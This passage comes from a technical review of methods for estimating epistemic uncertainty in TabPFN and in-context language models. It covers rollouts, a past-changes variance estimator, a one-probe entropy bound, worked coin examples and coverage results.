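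Nagler and Rügamer's method is a reasonable choice for a quick interval on one prediction, but TabMGP has the stronger case as a measure of TabPFN's epistemic uncertainty. That uncertainty shows in how the model's forecast responds to new data. TabMGP uses those responses at every step, while Nagler and Rügamer's fixed rule replaces them with weights chosen in advance. The rule's proof of convergence guarantees that a limit exists, but the example of three urns with the same forecast showed that exact martingales can have almost any spread.

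TabMGP's coverage results don't show that it recovered TabPFN's posterior. Even an exact posterior has the right coverage only on average over the prior. Suppose an unknown mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we see one observation with noise variance 1. The exact 95% posterior interval contains the true mean 99.4% of the time if the mean is 0 but only 41% of the time if it is 3. Both the near-perfect coverage on simulated numerical outcomes and the low coverage on simulated classes could come from a correctly recovered posterior whose prior suits the first problem but not the second. They could also come from errors in the rollouts.

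Coverage near 100% is especially hard to interpret. For a single normal quantity, making a correct 95% interval 1.5 times as wide raises its coverage to 99.7%, and doubling its width raises coverage to 99.99%. These two rates are hard to distinguish in an experiment with 100 tables, so coverage is informative only alongside the width of the intervals.

A direct check would need a network whose exact posterior can be computed, such as those Hülskamp and colleagues trained on a tractable prior. They compared only single forecasts, but rollouts from the same networks could be compared with the MCMC posterior for any quantity of interest.

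Their work also identifies a kind of uncertainty that rollouts from a single network cannot measure. Networks with the same design and training procedure, but different random seeds and simulated data, disagreed on the most probable class for about 6% to 8% of predictions on real datasets. This disagreement fell only slowly as the networks got larger. Fortini and colleagues call it a "category error" to treat uncertainty about a network's weights as uncertainty about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that the two kinds of uncertainty are separate and that both matter to the user. Their reply seems right in practice, since each network would produce its own martingale posterior from the same table, and averaging several networks' forecasts improved predictions at every size tested.

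## Estimates that need no imagined data or only a little

TabMGP's rollouts can take hours because TabPFN has to make a forecast for every imagined row. Fortini and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty without rollouts, from how much a model's forecasts changed as it received the real data. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* presents a method built for language models that uses imagined data, but only one observation at a time.

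### What past changes reveal

A rollout shows how far a forecast still has to move. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in the forecast caused by the $k$-th observation. Under the martingale property, changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the final forecast is the sum of the expected squares of all future changes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{final forecast})=\sum_{k>n}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k^2].$$

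In ordinary Bayesian models the changes shrink roughly in proportion to $1/k$. If the squared change at step $k$ is typically $c^2/k^2$, the changes after step $n$ add up to about $c^2/n$. The past changes give an estimate of $c^2$, because multiplying each squared change by $k^2$ removes the shrinkage:

$$V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\Delta_k^2,\qquad \text{epistemic variance}\approx\frac{V_n}{n}.$$

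Take the coin with 6 heads in 10 flips and a flat prior. The forecast starts at 0.5, and one possible order of the flips gives these values:

| Flip $k$ | Outcome | New forecast for heads | Change $\Delta_k$ | $k^2\Delta_k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.667 | +0.167 | 0.028 |
| 2 | tails | 0.500 | −0.167 | 0.111 |
| 3 | heads | 0.600 | +0.100 | 0.090 |
| 4 | heads | 0.667 | +0.067 | 0.071 |
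| 5 | tails | 0.571 | −0.095 | 0.227 |
| 6 | heads | 0.625 | +0.054 | 0.103 |
| 7 | tails | 0.556 | −0.069 | 0.236 |
| 8 | heads | 0.600 | +0.044 | 0.126 |
| 9 | tails | 0.545 | −0.055 | 0.241 |
| 10 | heads | 0.583 | +0.038 | 0.143 |

The last column adds up to 1.377, so $V_{10}=0.138$ and the estimated variance is 0.0138. The exact posterior variance is 0.0187. The estimated standard deviation is therefore 0.117, and the exact value is 0.137.

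The estimate is too low because the exact change is $\Delta_k=(y_k-g_{k-1})/(k+2)$, where $g_{k-1}$ is the previous forecast and $y_k$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Multiplying by $k$ doesn't quite cancel the $k+2$, especially for the early flips. For long records, $k^2\Delta_k^2$ is close to the squared forecasting error, which averages $\theta(1-\theta)$, the variance of one toss. Fortini and colleagues show that the estimate closely matches the exact posterior for one of their coin-trained transformers after 200 flips.

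A strong prior makes the error much larger. With the Beta(22, 16) prior from the urn example, which carries as much weight as 38 earlier flips, the changes start small and hardly shrink over the first ten flips. The formula then gives only about a tenth of the true posterior variance. It becomes accurate once there are far more than 38 real flips, but for a network such as TabPFN, nobody knows how much data the prior is equivalent to.

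### The theorem, data order and cost

The *predictive central limit theorem* of Fortini and colleagues gives conditions under which this estimate is valid for large $n$. The theorem applies to tables as well as coin flips. The analyst chooses one or more inputs and an event for each, such as recovery for a patient with given measurements. Given the real data, the limits of the forecasts for these events approximately follow a normal distribution centred on the current forecasts, with covariance matrix $V_n/n$. Here $V_n$ uses products of changes at different inputs in place of squared changes. The forecasts and their covariance come from real rows, so the analyst doesn't need to simulate future inputs.

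The theorem assumes that drift fades fast enough to meet the signed conditions described earlier, and that no single change is too large. It also assumes that the sum of squared future changes shrinks in proportion to $1/n^\gamma$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The formulas above use $\gamma=1$. Fortini and colleagues found support for this value in their coin-trained transformers but could not estimate $\gamma$ for TabPFN, so they assumed $\gamma=1$ there. If $\gamma$ were actually 0.5, this assumption would give about a third of the correct variance.

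The order of the data affects $V_n$ even if it doesn't affect the final forecast. If all six heads come first in the coin example, the estimated variance is 0.0158 instead of 0.0138. Fortini and colleagues warn that sorting a table by class makes the early changes deceptively small, and they shuffle the rows before starting. They also propose an estimator $U_n$ that doesn't depend on order. It adds one imagined row to the full table, measures the squared change in the forecast, and averages over many such rows:

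$$U_n=n^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{n+1}^2\mid y_{1:n}].$$

For the coin, $U_n/n$ is 0.0144. This estimator needs imagined data, but it never generates one imagined row from another, so errors can't accumulate as they do in a rollout.

Computing $V_n$ takes one forecast after each real observation. A table of 200 rows therefore requires 200 TabPFN passes, compared with 50,000 for the 100 rollouts of 500 rows in the TabMGP experiments. The same passes can produce forecasts for many test inputs at once. But the total compute grows with the cube of the number of rows, as it does for rollouts.

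### Coverage on simulated tables

Fortini and colleagues tested the method with TabPFN 2.5 on simulated tabular datasets with ten inputs. The target was the true probability that a numerical outcome falls at or below a threshold, or that a categorical outcome belongs to one particular class. They computed 95% bands at 100 input points for 50 datasets in each setting. The table shows how often a band contained the true probability at all 100 points, with the band's average width in brackets.

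| Data | Rows | Past changes ($V_n$) | One imagined row ($U_n$) | Bootstrap | Copula rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, constant noise | 200 | 88% (0.67) | 98% (0.81) | 100% (0.82) | 100% (0.98) |
| | 1,000 | 100% (0.44) | 100% (0.89) | 100% (0.73) | 100% (0.98) |
| Straight line, varying noise | 200 | 68% (0.65) | 90% (0.88) | 100% (0.87) | 98% (0.96) |
| | 1,000 | 100% (0.50) | 100% (1.08) | 100% (0.80) | 100% (0.95) |
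| Poisson counts, standardised | 200 | 48% (0.11) | 68% (0.14) | 100% (0.45) | 10% (0.10) |
| | 1,000 | 96% (0.18) | 100% (0.43) | 100% (0.38) | 0% (0.01) |
| Two classes | 200 | 90% (0.51) | 88% (0.59) | 100% (0.88) | not applicable |
| | 1,000 | 100% (0.39) | 98% (0.59) | 100% (0.88) | not applicable |
| Four classes | 200 | 62% (0.52) | 80% (0.69) | 100% (0.71) | not applicable |
| | 1,000 | 100% (0.44) | 100% (0.72) | 100% (0.70) | not applicable |

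With 200 rows, the bands from past changes were too narrow in every setting, and on the Poisson data they failed more than half the time. This could be because TabPFN's prior still had a strong influence at that size, although bias in its forecasts could have the same effect. With 1,000 rows, coverage was at least 96% in all five settings.

The copula rule of Nagler and Rügamer did very badly on the Poisson data. Its bands shrank to almost nothing, and with 1,000 rows, none of the 50 bands contained the truth at all 100 points. Fortini and colleagues attribute the failure to the Gaussian copula, but their tuning may also have contributed. Nagler and Rügamer fix the correlation $\rho$ at 0.99, whereas Fortini and colleagues chose the corresponding setting from the data. A value near zero would stop the forecast from changing.

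The band widths make the comparison with the bootstrap look clearer than it is. The bootstrap and copula bands have the same width at every point before the researchers cut them off at 0 and 1, so they must be wide enough for the most uncertain point, while the bands from the theorem vary in width. Using a separate interval for each point avoids this problem. With 1,000 rows, the bootstrap's intervals contained the truth 85% to 92% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% for the intervals based on past changes. The intervals based on past changes were also narrower in four of the five settings and equally wide on the Poisson data.

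Those rates are above the 95% target, and the excess is clearer with 80% intervals, which contained the truth 84% to 96% of the time. So the method tends to give intervals that are too narrow for small tables and too wide for larger ones.

Some of the bands also widened as data were added, which epistemic uncertainty should not do on average. The $V_n$ band on the Poisson data grew from 0.11 to 0.18. The $U_n$ band for the straight line with varying noise reached 1.08, wider than the whole range of a probability. One possible cause is small random errors in TabPFN's forecasts. If these errors don't shrink as the table grows, the $k^2$ weights magnify them, so they add an amount proportional to $n$ to the estimated variance. They affect $U_n$ about three times as much as $V_n$, which would fit the wider $U_n$ bands.

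Fortini and colleagues used family income to estimate the probability that a married woman had a job. With data on 753 women, they obtained uncertainty bands similar to those from a textbook Bayesian analysis with MCMC. They found similar agreement for the strength of 214 silicon-carbide fibres.

### Entropy, and uncertainty far from the data

For classes, Fortini and colleagues also split the entropy of the forecast, which is the expected log loss if the forecast is right. A normal distribution can extend below 0 or above 1, so they replace it with a Beta distribution $G$ that has the same mean and variance. The aleatoric part is the average entropy over this distribution, and the epistemic part is the remainder:

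$$\underbrace{h(g_n)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[h(G)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\text{epistemic},\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

For the coin's exact posterior, Beta(7, 5), the total uncertainty is 0.679 nats, of which 0.639 are aleatoric and 0.040 epistemic. Using the variance estimated from past changes instead would lower the epistemic part to about 0.03.

On simulated classification tasks, the aleatoric part was largest where the classes overlapped, as it should be. The epistemic part shrank with more data and, in a one-dimensional logistic regression, was largest far from the observed inputs. But on two harder tasks, with classes shaped like interlocking moons and spirals, TabPFN gave every class about the same probability far from the data, and the method classified nearly all of this uncertainty as aleatoric.

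If no real row ever moved the forecast at a distant point, the changes in the formula are all close to zero there, and so is $V_n$. The forecast therefore looks as settled as one for a coin known to be fair. In one sense it is settled, because if future inputs come from the same region as past ones, the forecast at the distant point will never move. But it will stay at TabPFN's default answer, not the true probability, which observations at that point would reveal.

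Rollouts that resample the observed inputs, such as TabMGP's, should have the same limitation. The copula rule avoids it by generating outcomes at the test input.

Fortini and colleagues suggest this behaviour could be useful in searches that should stay close to known examples, such as those for stable or non-toxic molecules. For most other purposes it is a serious flaw, because someone who takes "aleatoric" to mean "more data won't help" would stop collecting data where the model has none.

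### Asking about one imagined answer

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* estimates epistemic uncertainty by testing how much one imagined answer would help. To assess a prediction for a test input $x^*$, the method adds a *probe* $z$, which is another input without an answer. The language model gives a probability for each possible answer $u$ to the probe. The method then adds each answer to the prompt in turn and measures the entropy of the new forecast for $x^*$. The average of these entropies is

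$$V_a(z)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[H(y^*\mid x^*,u,z,\text{data})\big].$$

For a Bayesian model, $V_a(z)$ can't be lower than the aleatoric uncertainty. An imagined answer removes some of the epistemic uncertainty, but even perfect knowledge of the hidden parameter would leave the aleatoric part. Subtracting $V_a(z)$ from the total entropy therefore gives a *lower* bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

This holds for every probe, so the method tries several and keeps the smallest $V_a(z)$, which gives the tightest bound. In terms of information, this means choosing the probe whose answer has the most mutual information with the answer to $x^*$. If the probe is $x^*$ itself, that quantity is the mutual information between two repeated answers, described in the earlier section on repeated questions.

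The bound can be loose. For the coin of unknown bias before any tosses, it is 0.057 nats, the mutual information given earlier, while the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.193 nats.

The bound gets looser relative to the true value as the amount of real data grows. For the coin with 6 heads in 10 flips, the method's variance version gives a bound of 0.0014, only 1/13 of the true variance of 0.0187. A rollout that stopped after one flip would capture the same fraction. The estimator $U_n$ starts from the same one-step change of 0.0014 but multiplies it by $n$ to allow for later changes, which gives 0.0144. This is much closer to the true variance, but it relies on an assumed rate, which the bound does not need.

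The bound works best when epistemic uncertainty is large compared with noise. The paper derives exact formulas for Gaussian processes with the test input as the probe. By these formulas, the bound captures 85% of the epistemic uncertainty when the epistemic variance is 100 times the noise variance, but only about 1% when it is a hundredth of the noise variance. More probes would help, but the paper uses one at a time to keep the search manageable.

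### Coping with a lack of exchangeability

The bound is proved for Bayesian models, and language models are at best approximately Bayesian. Suppose a model forecasts 0.6 for heads and becomes more confident after any extra example, so that its forecast rises to 0.9 whatever the answer to the probe. The answer carries no information, but the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats, and the method would report the difference as epistemic uncertainty. Searching for the probe that gives the lowest entropy makes this problem worse, because the search favours probes that cause such errors.

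The paper averages forecasts over shuffled orderings of the real examples. It also checks the martingale property for a single step, which requires the average forecast after the imagined answer to match the original forecast. The method measures the mismatch by KL divergence and discards the probes with the largest values. In the example above, the mismatch is 0.31 nats, so the method would probably discard that probe.

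However, the cutoff depends on how the probes rank against each other, not on a fixed amount of drift, so some probes pass the filter even if all of them drift badly. The paper acknowledges that passing doesn't guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

In logistic regression tests, repeating the test input as the probe gave the lowest $V_a$ for both sizes of Qwen 2.5, but larger mismatches than most alternatives. Random probes gave weaker bounds, especially far from the data. The researchers settled on slightly altered versions of the test input. For questions in ordinary language, they had another language model rephrase the question.

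### Results with language models

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks were simulated regression and classification, with 15 to 200 examples in the prompt. As expected, epistemic uncertainty was lowest near the examples and grew with distance, while aleatoric uncertainty peaked near the boundary between classes. On the moons and spirals, which were among these tasks, the probes did not have the blind spot that past changes had. This is probably because the probes sit close to the test input, so an imagined answer can move the forecast even where there are no real data.

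The researchers used a bandit test to check whether the estimates lead to better decisions. The model chose among five buttons for 200 rounds, and one button paid out 20 percentage points more often than the rest. In each round, the algorithm picked the button whose estimated reward plus a multiple of its uncertainty was highest. The researchers compared epistemic variance with total variance as the measure of uncertainty, using ten runs per setting.

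With the larger Qwen model, when the algorithm used total variance, it never chose the best button in the last 100 rounds in 10% to 80% of runs, depending on the setting. This never happened with epistemic variance, whose advantage is that it avoids the worst outcomes. The average results were mixed, and ten runs are too few to say much about them. When the best button gave a reward 80% of the time, the average loss per round was 0.050 with epistemic variance and 0.076 with total variance, for the smaller of the two multiples tested. When it gave a reward 70% of the time, total variance did better, with a loss of 0.035 compared with 0.068 for epistemic variance.

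Results on real questions were weaker. The prompt contained 15 yes-or-no questions from one dataset, and the task was to recognise questions from another dataset by their higher uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty scored higher than total uncertainty for four of the six pairs of datasets, but it beat guessing (a score of 0.5) for only three, with scores of 0.60, 0.78 and 0.78. Its lowest score was 0.40. The researchers note that the datasets may not differ enough for a fair test, but these results give little reason to rely on the method for detecting unfamiliar questions.

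### Comparison with rollouts

The table compares the methods for a yes-or-no prediction based on 15 real examples. It assumes 100 rollouts, each long enough to capture 90% of a coin's posterior variance.

| | Long rollouts | Past changes ($V_n$) | One probe at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A full distribution for any quantity of interest | A variance, with a normal distribution around the forecast | A lower bound on epistemic uncertainty |
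| Main assumption | Forecasts on generated data converge to the right limits | Drift is small and changes shrink at a known rate | The model is Bayesian, or close to it for one imagined step |
| Forecasts needed | About 15,000 | 16 for each ordering of the data | 46 for each ordering, with 15 probes |
| Tests on language models | Yes, with frequent drift | None so far | Yes, with mixed results |

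Rollouts take more compute, but they capture the shape of the posterior as well as its width. After ten heads in ten flips with a flat prior, the exact 95% interval for the coin's bias runs from 0.72 to almost 1. An interval estimated from past changes in the forecast runs from 0.84 to 0.99, because every flip matched the forecast and changed it only a little. Estimates of rare events based on past changes are therefore likely to be overconfident. Rollouts from the same model would reproduce the skewed posterior, including the small probability that the coin is much less biased than the ten flips suggest.

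*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* objects that rollouts require the analyst to choose a parameter, which may have little to do with the hidden parameter in the model's own predictions. This objection applies to the statistical models in the paper's comparison, but not to rollouts that record the model's final forecast.

Past changes in the forecast would take especially little computation for a language model, because a single pass over a record of coin flips already gives the forecast after every flip, whereas TabPFN needs a separate pass for each. The resulting estimate would also expose some failures. For a model that gives each new flip a constant weight of 0.12, like the one Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1, the estimated standard deviation after 100 flips of a fair coin would be about 0.35, seven times the correct value. It would also grow with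 the length of the record, which is a clear warning that the forecasts are not settling.
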